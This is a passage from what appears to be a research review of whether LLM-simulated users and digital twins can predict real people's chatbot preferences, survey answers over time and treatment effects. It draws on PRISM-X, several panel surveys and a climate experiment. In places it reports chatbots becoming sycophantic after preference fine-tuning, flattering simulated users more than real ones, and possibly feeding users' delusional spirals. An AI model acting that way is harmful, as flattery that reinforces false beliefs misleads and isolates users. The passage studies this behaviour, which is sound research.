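The people came from PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had described themselves and their values, written a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated replies from chatbots. In September 2025, almost two years later, 530 of them from 52 countries returned for a session of about an hour. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

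- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the base model after further training on all the PRISM participants' ratings.
- The personalised model had the same training but also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own ratings.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with no extra training, whose instructions described the participant in words.

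Participants made the comparison four times: on any subject they liked, on one that reflected their values, on a controversial subject, and on their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent the same opening message to all four chatbots, talked with them side by side for at least two minutes, and ranked them from best to worst. Overall, they preferred the personalised model, followed by the pooled, base and prompted models. The margins were modest. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the base model and the prompted model 3.6 points below it.

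### Judging real transcripts and holding new conversations

GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, values and wishes for AI behaviour from the 2023 profile. This makes the simulated person a digital twin, like those other researchers have tested on panel surveys. In the judgement condition, GPT-4o read the four transcripts from one of the person's trials and ranked the chatbots as that person would. In the dynamic condition, it received only the instruction about the subject, held its own conversations with the same four chatbots for as many turns as the person had taken, and then ranked them.

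Both conditions are back-tests, since GPT-4o never saw the rankings it had to predict. The dynamic condition is closer to how researchers would simulate months of use, because transcripts of future conversations don't exist. It is also harder to score fairly, because a chatbot that was tactful with the real person may have been clumsy with the simulated one, and then even a perfect counterpart would rank it differently. Giving GPT-4o the person's real opening message removed some of the difference between the real and simulated conversations but did not improve its accuracy.

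### Right about the group, mostly wrong about the person

To compare the groups, Kirk and colleagues fitted one Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings and another to the simulated ones. The model gives each chatbot a "worth", and a chatbot's chance of being ranked first is its share of the chatbots' total worth. The human and simulated worths correlated at 0.99 in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic condition. The dynamic condition also matched the human order, while the judgement condition swapped the personalised and pooled models.

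These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each rests on only four chatbots, and the length of a chatbot's first reply predicts people's choices almost as well. First replies averaged 355 characters for both the personalised and pooled models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. After reading them, people chose the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the base model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. Average length and choice rate correlated at 0.97, so a simulator that only counted characters would have looked excellent. Agreement was weaker in another study, which used newer simulators. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle people's emotions, reports rank correlations with a human ranking of 0.82 for one simulator and 0.70 for another. Each simulator also gave its own underlying model a higher score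 than the other simulator did.

For individuals, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order. Four chatbots make six pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C, D and the simulation predicts B, A, C, D, the two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree only on A and B, so

$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and random guessing averages 0. The results below cover 1,855 trials, and the share of agreeing pairs is calculated from tau as $(1+\tau)/2$.

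| Comparison with the person's ranking | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging real transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The third row is the self-consistency ceiling, which is how well people's ratings matched their own rankings. People rated each chatbot from 0 to 100 and also ranked all four. The two answers often disagreed, so no simulation can be expected to match the rankings perfectly.

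The ceiling of 0.57 is approximate. It may be too high because people gave the ratings and the ranking minutes apart in the same trial, and they might have agreed with themselves less if they had ranked the same conversations again a month later. It may also be too low because both answers contain noise, whereas predictions that matched a person's settled preference would be compared with only one noisy answer. If slips are independent and equally common in both answers, such predictions would reach a tau of $\sqrt{0.57}$, or about 0.75. GPT-4o is far below both figures.

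Random order is also a weak baseline, because a predictor can beat it without knowing anything about the individual. The published odds imply that people ranked the personalised model first in about a third of trials, so always naming that model would have identified the favourite about as often as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. The dynamic condition therefore gives little evidence that the personas helped. If the same odds hold for the lower places, predicting the group's order for everybody would give a tau of about 0.22, the same as GPT-4o achieved with the real transcripts. But with those transcripts GPT-4o identified the favourite 40% of the time, more often than always naming the personalised model would, so the judgement condition captured something about individual preferences or particular conversations.

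A simulation can predict a group's overall ranking while mispredicting individuals' choices, because errors that favour no particular chatbot cancel out over many trials. Position bias is one such error. The researchers shuffled the order of the chatbots, so without this bias each position would have been ranked best in about a quarter of trials. People came close to that, with a slight preference for the last position (28.6%). GPT-4o ranked the first transcript best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. After its own conversations the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, although it was told to ignore the order. Shuffling stops this bias from helping any one chatbot in the overall ranking, but the bias still makes predictions for individuals less accurate.

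Errors of this kind may be acceptable for finding out which of two chatbots leaves the average user lonelier, but not for claims about vulnerable people, because those claims depend on the simulation distinguishing vulnerable people from everyone else.

### What the simulated people talked about

The simulated users chose different subjects from the real people, favouring long-running policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised subjects such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. A simulation of next year's chatbot use would also miss events that have not happened yet.

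The simulated users also resembled one another. Kirk and colleagues turned each user's messages into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measured the distances between users who had the same instruction. Real users were much further apart than simulated ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, exceeded 0.90 for every subject. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real conversations varied most and simulated ones stayed tightly clustered. Running more personas would not help much if their conversations are nearly the same.

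GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages on a scale of 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.4 for sycophancy, against 1.2 for real users, who almost never flattered the chatbot. Simulated users also treated the chatbot more like a friend (4.4 against 2.2), disclosed more about themselves (3.9 against 2.5), and recited their personas more (3.6 against 1.4), as a user would by mentioning their age and core values at the start of a chat about dinner. They averaged 2.3 for naturalness, against 7.3 for real users, despite an instruction to be casual and brief. The grader was less consistent when it scored the naturalness of simulated messages, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that inconsistency.

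In response, the chatbots' replies to simulated users scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy, 0.85 higher for specificity and 1.25 higher for willingness to give opinions than their replies to the people being simulated. For comparison, fine-tuning on people's preferences had raised sycophancy by 0.50. The difference in sycophancy is a problem for Steinhardt's proposal to measure propensity with short simulations.

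Simulated and real users both tended to rank chatbots first when their replies were longer, more specific and more sycophantic, although sycophancy had a somewhat stronger effect in the dynamic condition, according to the appendix. They differed on relationship-seeking (how much a chatbot acts like a companion instead of a tool), which is important in a study of companion chatbots. Each extra point of relationship-seeking raised the odds of a real person ranking the chatbot first by 12%, but it gave no such advantage with simulated users who held their own conversations.

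### How user and chatbot influence each other

To look for a feedback loop between user and chatbot, the researchers scored every message in conversations where the user had written at least three times, and fitted cross-lagged regressions. These predict each party's score from the other's latest message and from that party's own previous score. If $U_t$ is the user's score in round $t$ and $M_t$ is the score of the chatbot's reply, then

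$$U_t = b\,M_{t-1} + c\,U_{t-1} + \dots$$

$$M_t = e\,U_t + f\,M_{t-1} + \dots$$

where the dots stand for a constant, a term for the individual participant and a term for which chatbot was talking. Only the two fine-tuned chatbots entered this analysis.

| Trait and conversation | Chatbot to user ($b$) | User to chatbot ($e$) | User's own lag ($c$) | Chatbot's own lag ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
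| Sycophancy, human | 0.057 | 0.151 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy, simulated | 0.057 | −0.084 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Relationship-seeking, human | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Relationship-seeking, simulated | −0.016 | −0.084 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

In human conversations, more sycophancy from either party predicted more from the other. The simulation reproduced the path from chatbot to user almost exactly, but the path from user to chatbot had the opposite sign, so when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. For relationship-seeking, neither path matched the human data. The simulated users started out friendly and mostly stayed that way whatever the chatbot did, which their large own-lag coefficient reflects. A simulator like this could not show people being put off by a cold chatbot or drawn in by a warm one.

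A short calculation shows what the wrong sign would do in a longer run. It is an illustration that carries the published coefficients further than the conversations behind them. Suppose something keeps the user one point more sycophantic than usual in every message, and let $m_t$ be the resulting change in the chatbot's score:

$$\text{human:}\quad m_t = 0.151 + 0.39\,m_{t-1}$$

$$\text{simulated:}\quad m_t = -0.084 + 0.25\,m_{t-1}$$

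Starting from zero, the human version gives 0.151, 0.210 and 0.233 in the first three rounds and settles near 0.248. The simulated version gives −0.084, −0.105 and −0.110 and settles near −0.112. The gap between them grows from 0.235 in the first round to 0.36, then levels off because the own-lag coefficients are below 1. But the simulation's error in the total amount of flattery the user has received keeps growing, from 1.6 points after five rounds to 7.0 after twenty. Even though no single reply looks far off, the prediction gets worse with every round if loneliness or false belief depends on accumulated exposure.

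In the human data, one extra point from the user adds 0.151 to the chatbot's score, which adds less than 0.01 to the user's next message, so the effect is too small to cause a runaway spiral. The regressions also don't prove that either party influences the other, since a cheerful subject could make both more complimentary. The change of sign between real and simulated users has other possible explanations too. Nine in ten real users received the lowest possible sycophancy score for the whole conversation, so the human estimate describes what happens when a blunt user becomes slightly less blunt. A chatbot might respond warmly to that but hold back when a user is already gushing. The equations also have no term for the round number, so a simulated user who grew more sycophantic while the chatbot became less so could produce a negative coefficient even if neither reacted to the other.

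### What the two years do and do not provide

*PRISM-X* measured participants two years apart but did not observe their chatbot use in between. The share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. Their stated wishes changed less. When shown what they had written about ideal AI behaviour, 92% agreed that it still represented them, although 47% made some edits. This suggests that outdated profiles were not the main reason for GPT-4o's poor individual predictions. The study doesn't show whether a simulation could have predicted the rise in use, because the researchers never asked GPT-4o to predict it.

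The feedback paths cover an even shorter time, a few messages within one conversation. The experiment has no data on whether a user who was flattered on Monday is more flattering when they return on Thursday.

### Newer and purpose-built simulators

GPT-4o was an old model by the time the study appeared, and Kirk and colleagues call their persona prompts a common but fairly naive method. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a better simulator, though several teams have tested parts of it.

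Better prompts alone seem unlikely to be enough. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of people searching for information by chat, found, as *PRISM-X* did, that the simulated user was better at judging than at conversing. Its judgements of relevance agreed with those of human assessors, but it wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Even after the researchers tried telling it to be terse and showing it real messages, a classifier could distinguish simulated from real sessions, scoring at least 0.85 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

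Training a model specifically to play users works better. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, had an AI agent handle customer-service tasks. It succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of those played by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, presumably because these simulated customers were so cooperative. With simulators trained on human conversations, the success rate came within about ten percentage points of the human figure. However, trained simulators are harder to adapt to new user profiles, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), and a study of many different personas would need to adapt them. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained simulators on the PRISM conversations themselves and held back 128 participants for testing. It tested the simulators on writing a participant's next message,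 so it covers response realism but not the rankings or feedback paths.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) is the closest test of feedback with current models. It uses moments from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, when the chatbot challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

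Part of that difference depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the chatbot had misread its request, and if every such message counts, the difference from real users disappears. Another language model read 40 of these messages and classed about half as disguised insistence. Counting only those would leave a smaller gap. Other simulators did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, by margins fairly close to the human one, but all three pushed back too often overall. Sonnet did so after half of all challenges.

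Luna's reactions depended more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a position that a language model judged to be false, 12.2% of real users pushed back, compared with 58.1% of Luna's simulated users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. Luna made fewer such corrections when told to use only what the user had shown they knew, but still made them far more often than people did. Huang cautions that the model judging correctness came from the same family as Luna, so "false" partly means false according to what those models have learned.

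This failure matters for the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled. A simulated user that keeps correcting its own false beliefs would escape many spirals that real people might not, so a long simulation with Luna could make a sycophantic chatbot look safer than it is.

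## Panel surveys: predicting people's later answers

*PRISM-X* measured the same people twice, two years apart, but did not ask its simulated participants to predict what had changed. Panel surveys allow that test because the same people answer many of the same questions in successive waves. A researcher puts one person's answers up to some date, or a summary of them, into a language model's prompt. The model then acts as the person's digital twin and answers questions from a later wave. The researcher withholds the person's real answers to those questions until scoring.

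The panels in this section test an assumption behind every simulation of long-term chatbot use, that a language model can predict a particular person's answers over time. The panels do not study chatbot use itself. The published studies vary in how fully they test the assumption. Some give the model answers from the same survey wave it has to predict, and some never show it how the person answered the same question before.

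### A Dutch panel with a cut-off at 2023

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues used LISS, a panel of Dutch households recruited by random sampling. They built twins from answers given before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 and 2024. They drew a sample of 500 for each of two tasks from the 6,276 people with usable records, keeping the mix of age, gender and household type. Within each group they favoured people who had answered the most questions, so the twins were based on more answers than a typical panel member would supply.

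GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each simulated every person in the sample, using four kinds of persona. The simplest contained 34 background facts, such as age and income bracket. A richer one added a profile of up to 1,500 words that GPT-5.4 had written from the person's earlier answers. The two fullest also included the earlier answers most relevant to the question, selected by shared words in one and by similarity of meaning in the other. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also answered every question with no information about the person.

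LISS repeats its core questionnaires, on subjects such as health, work and religion, and adds one-off questionnaires on particular topics. On the core questions, GPT-5.4 with no persona gave the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time. Background facts raised this to 50.7%, and the best twin, simulated by Gemini, reached 53.6%. On the one-off questions, the best twin gave the exact answer 46.7% of the time, against 44.5% with no persona. Adding personal information to the prompt raised accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it improved the match to the group's overall answers more. On the core questions, the distance between the real and simulated distributions of answers, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

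The twins came closest to the real distributions on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest off on personality and on social integration and leisure, the subjects closest to what companion chatbot researchers want to predict. Accuracy was about the same across genders, ages and households, but it depended heavily on how unusual a person's answers were. On questions where most people agreed, the best twins scored about 0.75 out of 1 for respondents with common answers, and scores fell as questions divided people more or as respondents gave rarer answers. The twins would therefore be less accurate for vulnerable users if what makes those users vulnerable also makes their answers rare.

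Jia and colleagues also clustered the real respondents by their answers and did the same with the twins. On the core questions, the two sets of clusters agreed little better than chance in most settings. A researcher who used twins like these to look for types of user, such as lonely people who rarely go out, would probably find types that don't exist in the panel.

The study uses regressions and other statistical models to predict when the twin will be right, but none to predict what the person will say. The best model was correct 75.7% of the time on core questions, where the twin was right about 53% of the time. Its strongest predictor was how much people's answers to a question varied. Jia and colleagues say they left out the rule "always give the most common answer" because it requires the answers that the twins are supposed to predict.

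That is a fair objection to using the 2023 answers, but LISS had also asked its core questions in earlier years, so the most common earlier answer and each person's own earlier answer were available before the cut-off. The twins did not receive those either. For the core questions, they had only the person's history of one-off questionnaires. The test therefore shows how well answers on other subjects predict someone's views, but not whether a twin can follow the same person's answer to the same question from one year to the next.

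### How Twin-2K-500 scores held-out answers

Many digital-twin studies use Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans collected for this purpose. Each person answered 500 questions over three waves, and the dataset's makers held out 88 of them, spread over 17 tasks (Ye, Deng and Candogan, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026). Sixteen of the tasks are classic experiments on judgement and bias. The other shows people 40 products with prices and asks whether they would buy each one. Participants repeated all 17 tasks in a fourth wave, and the rate at which their answers matched their earlier ones serves as a ceiling for the twins' accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the original twins reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of that ceiling.

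These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because "accuracy" here includes partial credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the example of a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5. The twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83. If people's answers were spread evenly over the seven options, random answers would score 0.62 on average, and a twin that always answered 4 would score 0.71 without distinguishing between people.

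Real results show the same weakness. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an evaluation on Twin-2K-500 by Peng and colleagues, in which twins with the full survey history had an accuracy of 0.748, twins with 14 demographic facts 0.746, a model with an empty persona 0.734 and random answers 0.629. The correlation between twins and people, calculated across respondents for each outcome, was only 0.197. Kinzinger and Hartmann built their own twins from a German household panel and reached a best accuracy of 0.788 and a best correlation of 0.590. The two studies used different questions and models, so these figures don't show which method is better. But the accuracies differ by only four points, while the second correlation is three times the first. Correlation measures whether the twins' predictions are higher for people who score higher, which accuracy largely misses.

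Deng, Ye and Candogan used the repeated wave for a stricter test in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). They took 30 people and 20 products that had played no part in building their method, and scored each predicted purchase against the person's answers in both Wave 3 and Wave 4. People gave the same answer both times in 85.0% of cases. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was right 57% of the time in Wave 3 and 56% in Wave 4 when given the whole survey history. With a short persona built from seven relevant questions, plus a rule for when to use them, it was right 62% and 63% of the time. Because the gain appears in both waves, it is less likely to come from noise in one set of answers.

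Deng and colleagues report these scores as 67% and 73% of the human ceiling in Wave 3. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be 50% accurate, which is 59% of that ceiling. The twin with the whole history closed about a fifth of the gap between guessing and the ceiling, and the twin with the short persona closed about a third.

The results also depend on how the questions are weighted. Ye and colleagues found that organising the persona under three headings raised overall accuracy by just over one percentage point with two small models. Of the 120 scored items in that average, 40 came from the pricing task. When they weighted all 17 tasks equally, the overall gain remained significant for only one of the two models.

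### Dates and invented events in the COVID-19 panel

COVID-Dynamic followed Americans through 16 waves from April 2020 to January 2021, a period when people's circumstances changed fast. Its core sample is 1,177 people who completed at least eight waves. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built a separate twin of each person for each wave, using demographics from the first wave and the person's other answers from the wave being predicted. A twin for August 2020 was therefore given the person's August answers about the pandemic. Filling in the missing parts of that questionnaire is easier than forecasting from April what the person would say in August.

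For the tenth wave, most models scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on accuracy, with Gemma-4-31B-it highest. Correlations across people on a single item were consistently lower than correlations across items within a single person. Within-person correlations are easier to get right because some items draw higher answers from nearly everyone, so a twin that captures this pattern will reproduce much of anybody's profile. The twins' answers also bunched towards the middle, too high for people who scored low and too low for people who scored high. As a floor, Zhang and Ma used 1,000 sets of random answers, not a statistical forecast. When they ran the same kind of test on Twin-2K-500, the correlations across people for about half of the tasks fell within the range that random answers produce.

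To find out whether the twins' answers depended on when the survey took place, Zhang and Ma kept the tenth wave's personas and questions fixed and changed the time information in the prompt. The true date was 8 August 2020. Some prompts described the real pandemic, with either the correct date or none. Others described an invented "BEIGUO pandemic", with no date, the correct date, a past date or a future date. Each of these six versions ran with and without a summary of the COVID-19 situation at the time, including unemployment and state restrictions, for twelve conditions in total. They also asked questions to check whether the model had registered the date and event in the prompt.

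The models usually had, but this barely changed their scores. Across the conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.765 to 0.770 for DeepSeek V4-Flash, from 0.784 to 0.788 for Gemma and from 0.767 to 0.771 for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Only gpt-oss-120b did worse with invented events and past dates, at 0.736 to 0.749. In a further test over all 16 waves, adding the correct date and a summary of events did not consistently help DeepSeek V4-Flash.

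Zhang and Ma conclude that the models register the date but give it little weight. Part of the result may instead be because the persona already included what the person had said about the pandemic that week, so the correct date may have added no information. It is harder to explain why the wrong dates didn't lower accuracy, as they should have if the answers depended on them. Even so, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the answers were the same, since a false date could make some answers worse and others better. A better test would give the twin only the person's April answers and ask it to predict the August ones. The date would then be the twin's main clue to what had happened in between.

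A simulator might mark time with a sentence such as "three months have passed". If that sentence affects answers as little as the dates did, a simulated nurse will answer in month three much as she did in month one, unless the conversations themselves change her answers. The models in this test also had the advantage of training on years of writing about the pandemic, while a model simulating next year's chatbot use will have no comparable record to draw on.

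### What a twin scores by predicting no change

The persistence baseline predicts that each person's later score will equal their earlier one. In the pricing task above, repeating everyone's Wave 3 answer would predict their Wave 4 answer correctly 85.0% of the time. That accuracy is a ceiling for a twin that was never given the person's Wave 3 answer, and a baseline for one that was.

Suppose a loneliness scale has an average of 50 in the first wave and 47 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 both times, and the scores at the two waves correlate at 0.8. Let $X$ be a person's first score and $Y$ the second. A twin that predicts $\hat{Y} = X$ achieves a correlation of 0.8 with the real later scores, which would look excellent in any of the studies above. But it predicts an average of 50, so it misses the whole fall of 3 points. It also misses every individual change, and these are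 not small:

$$\mathrm{SD}(Y - X) = \sqrt{10^2 + 10^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 10 \times 10} = \sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$$

Some people's loneliness scores fell by 10 points or more while others' rose, but the twin predicts no change for any of them. The correlation can't show this error, because shifting everyone's predicted score by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

A simple regression does better. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, partly because a bad week or a careless answer had pushed the first score up or down. If the researcher can estimate the new average from other data, the best straight-line prediction is

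$$\hat{Y} = 47 + 0.8\,(X - 50)$$

The rule predicts a score of 63 for someone who scored 70, and 31 for someone who scored 30. The table compares it with three other rules. "Typical error" is the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily.

| Prediction | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with later scores | Correlation with individual changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
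| Repeat the first score | 50 | 10 | 0.80 | None, as it predicts no change | 7.0 |
| First score minus 3 | 47 | 10 | 0.80 | None, as everyone changes equally | 6.3 |
| Regression | 47 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 6.0 |
| Regression plus random noise | 47 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| Real second wave | 47 | 10 | | | |

The regression's predictions correlate at 0.32 with individual changes only because they pull everyone towards the average. The regression has no information about what happened to anyone between the waves. A twin whose predicted changes correlate at 0.3 with the real ones may therefore have captured nothing about those people's lives, so showing only that the correlation is above zero is too weak a test.

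The regression also gives too little spread, 8 points instead of 10, although it has the smallest typical error. The bunching that Zhang and Ma observed is therefore not always a fault, because the best guess about a person is often closer to the average than that person's true score. But a simulated population needs the full spread, because the number of people above a threshold for severe loneliness depends on the extreme scores. In this example, if the scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of real people score above 63.5 in the second wave, but the regression puts only about 2% there. Adding random noise restores the spread but makes predictions for individuals worse, so no single set of predictions is best for both purposes.

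Average level and average change also need separate scores, at least when the simulation generates both waves. If people's real average falls from 50 to 47, a simulation that goes from 55 to 52 gets the change right but both levels wrong. One that goes from 55 to 47 gets the final level right but shows a fall of 8 points instead of 3. Either error can occur when the model generates the simulated users' starting questionnaire scores.

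### Studies that score movement between waves

Some newer studies come closer to testing change. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) used Americans' Changing Lives, a panel survey with six waves from 1986 to 2019. Models predicted a person's answer in 2019 from all the earlier waves, including earlier answers to the same question. Across 35 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, accuracy on this task improved more slowly with scale than on most tasks about opinions or behaviour in experiments. Fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters also showed no clear benefit from size. One possible reason is that even a weak model can copy a person's last answer, and any change from that answer is hard to predict from a survey record. The models tested are well behind today's best, so the slow trend is stronger evidence about the difficulty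 of the task than about any current system.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, simulated 100 members of Understanding Society, a British household panel, through 15 waves. They compared how often real and simulated people moved from one answer to another between adjacent waves. Their method, LifeMem, stores events from a person's survey record and trains a small set of extra model weights for each person, updated wave by wave. LifeMem came closest to the human pattern of movement with all three models tested, but with one of them, Ministral, its lead over a fixed demographic profile was not statistically significant.

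A simpler method in the same study, adding relevant life events to Ministral's prompt, brought the model's answers closer to the real distribution, cutting the divergence from 6.8 to 4.3. But it made the pattern of movement between waves less accurate, raising the mismatch from 0.36 to 0.47, which a study that scored only the answers at each wave would have missed.

The movement score compares whole populations, so it can miss errors about individuals. If ten people became dissatisfied with their lives and ten others became satisfied, a simulation that swapped the two groups would still score perfectly. Wang and colleagues also kept only people who answered every wave, so their results provide little evidence about panel members who dropped out.

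Simulated people can also appear to change because the model answers inconsistently. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated respondents who were asked the same questions twice with real people who had answered twice, ten days apart. The real people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With one Qwen model, the answers of standard personas did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, even though no events were simulated between the two answers. The paper's own type of persona reduced this to 7.4%. A researcher therefore needs to know how much simulated answers change when the questions are simply repeated before she attributes a change to three months of chatbot use.

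The size of a change seems harder to get right than its direction. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) found this when it had language models rate long records of experience.

### From survey twins to chatbot users

Success on a panel would support one part of a long-term simulation, its predictions of how people change when nobody intervenes. But a twin could predict those changes well and still be wrong about how a chatbot would affect them. None of these panel tests varied whether people used a chatbot, or which one, and their twins chose answers from a list without holding a conversation.

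The outcomes that transfer best are probably not the ones of most interest. Good scores on religion or household composition are weak evidence that a model can predict loneliness, and the LISS twins were least accurate on topics close to it. Long time spans are not enough either. The last two waves of Americans' Changing Lives were eight years apart, but both were completed before companion chatbots were in wide use. A model that handles ordinary ageing and job changes may have no basis for predicting the effects of a new product.

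Researchers could run a closer test with existing data. They could build a twin of each returning member of the Character.AI cohort from the first survey alone, have it predict that person's answers to the second, and compare the predictions with those of the persistence baseline and of a regression fitted to other members of the cohort. If the twins were more accurate than both at predicting whose well-being fell, that would be the first evidence of this kind about actual chatbot users, though it wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the fall.

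## Randomised experiments: predicting effects rather than answers

To claim that a chatbot makes a user lonelier is to compare two outcomes for the same person: her loneliness after using it, and her loneliness on the same date if she had not. Nobody can observe both. If $Y_i(1)$ is person $i$'s score with the chatbot and $Y_i(0)$ is her score without it, the average treatment effect is

$$\tau = \text{average of } \big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big)$$

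A randomised experiment estimates the average treatment effect, $\tau$, as the difference between the average outcomes of the treatment and control groups. A digital twin that predicts someone's later survey answers has predicted only one of the two outcomes needed to calculate the effect on that person, which are their answers with the treatment and their answers without it.

A simulation can closely predict both group averages and still miss the effect. Suppose real people average 44 out of 100 for loneliness after twelve weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, and 40 after twelve weeks with one that disagrees when it has reason to.

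| | Sycophantic | Disagreeing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 44 | 40 | +4 |
| Simulated users | 42 | 42 | 0 |

Each simulated average is within two points of the human one, which would count as excellent response realism, but the simulation shows no effect. Another simulation might reproduce the effect but get the averages wrong.

| | Sycophantic | Disagreeing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
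| Real people | 44 | 40 | +4 |
| Simulated users | 64 | 60 | +4 |

If every simulated user is far too lonely by the same amount in both conditions, the simulation still predicts the effect exactly, because the errors cancel. If a simulation is off by $e_1$ in one condition and $e_0$ in the other, its error in the effect is $e_1 - e_0$. Checking each condition separately can't show whether the two errors differ enough to matter. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, satisfaction with human company differed between conditions by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, so two errors of a tenth of a point in opposite directions would be enough to hide the effect.

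### Answers and effects in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. Their human data come from an experiment that assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. The interventions included a statement of the scientific consensus and an exercise in writing a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees (up to eight) a participant earned by working on a task. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

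GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each received a participant's profile, including age, country, education, possessions and politics. For participants in a treated group, the prompt also contained the text of the intervention. The researchers compared the models with two simple statistical methods, ordinary regression and a variant called LASSO.

| | Average error in a person's score | Average error in an effect |
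|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ratio of the averages | 1.07 | 2.10 |

The language models predicted people's scores about as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. Comparing only the errors in scores would have missed this difference.

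The regressions had an advantage, though, because Li and Ji fitted them separately for each condition, using data from people who had received the intervention. A researcher forecasting the effect of a new chatbot has no such data, so the 2.10 doesn't show that a regression would beat a language model at that task. The main comparison also leaves out the simplest baseline, which predicts that every intervention has no effect. This baseline is the equivalent of the persistence baseline in panel studies, and it is hard to beat when real effects are small.

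Across countries, the rank correlation between error in predicting answers and error in predicting effects was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers best, only Chile, China and Portugal were among the ten where it predicted effects best. Noise in the human data probably explains part of why the correlation is so weak. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each group. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone moves a measured effect by about 3 points on average, which no simulation can predict.

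Noise is a poorer explanation for what happened when Li and Ji chose between prompts, since every prompt faced the same human results. They made the choice as a researcher without experimental results would have to, by seeing which prompts best reproduced the answers of 5,093 people in the control group. They took two forward:

- One added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. It gave the lowest error in individual scores with all three models, yet it raised the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.
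- The other told the model to reason from the person's values to their beliefs, sense of obligation and behaviour. It lowered the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but its effect on individual errors was mixed.

The more realistic prompt was therefore worse for estimating effects. The improved figures also come fairly close to those of the regressions, which suggests that language models contain some usable information about effects and that a prompt's realism is a poor guide to how well it extracts that information.

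### Belief and action too closely linked

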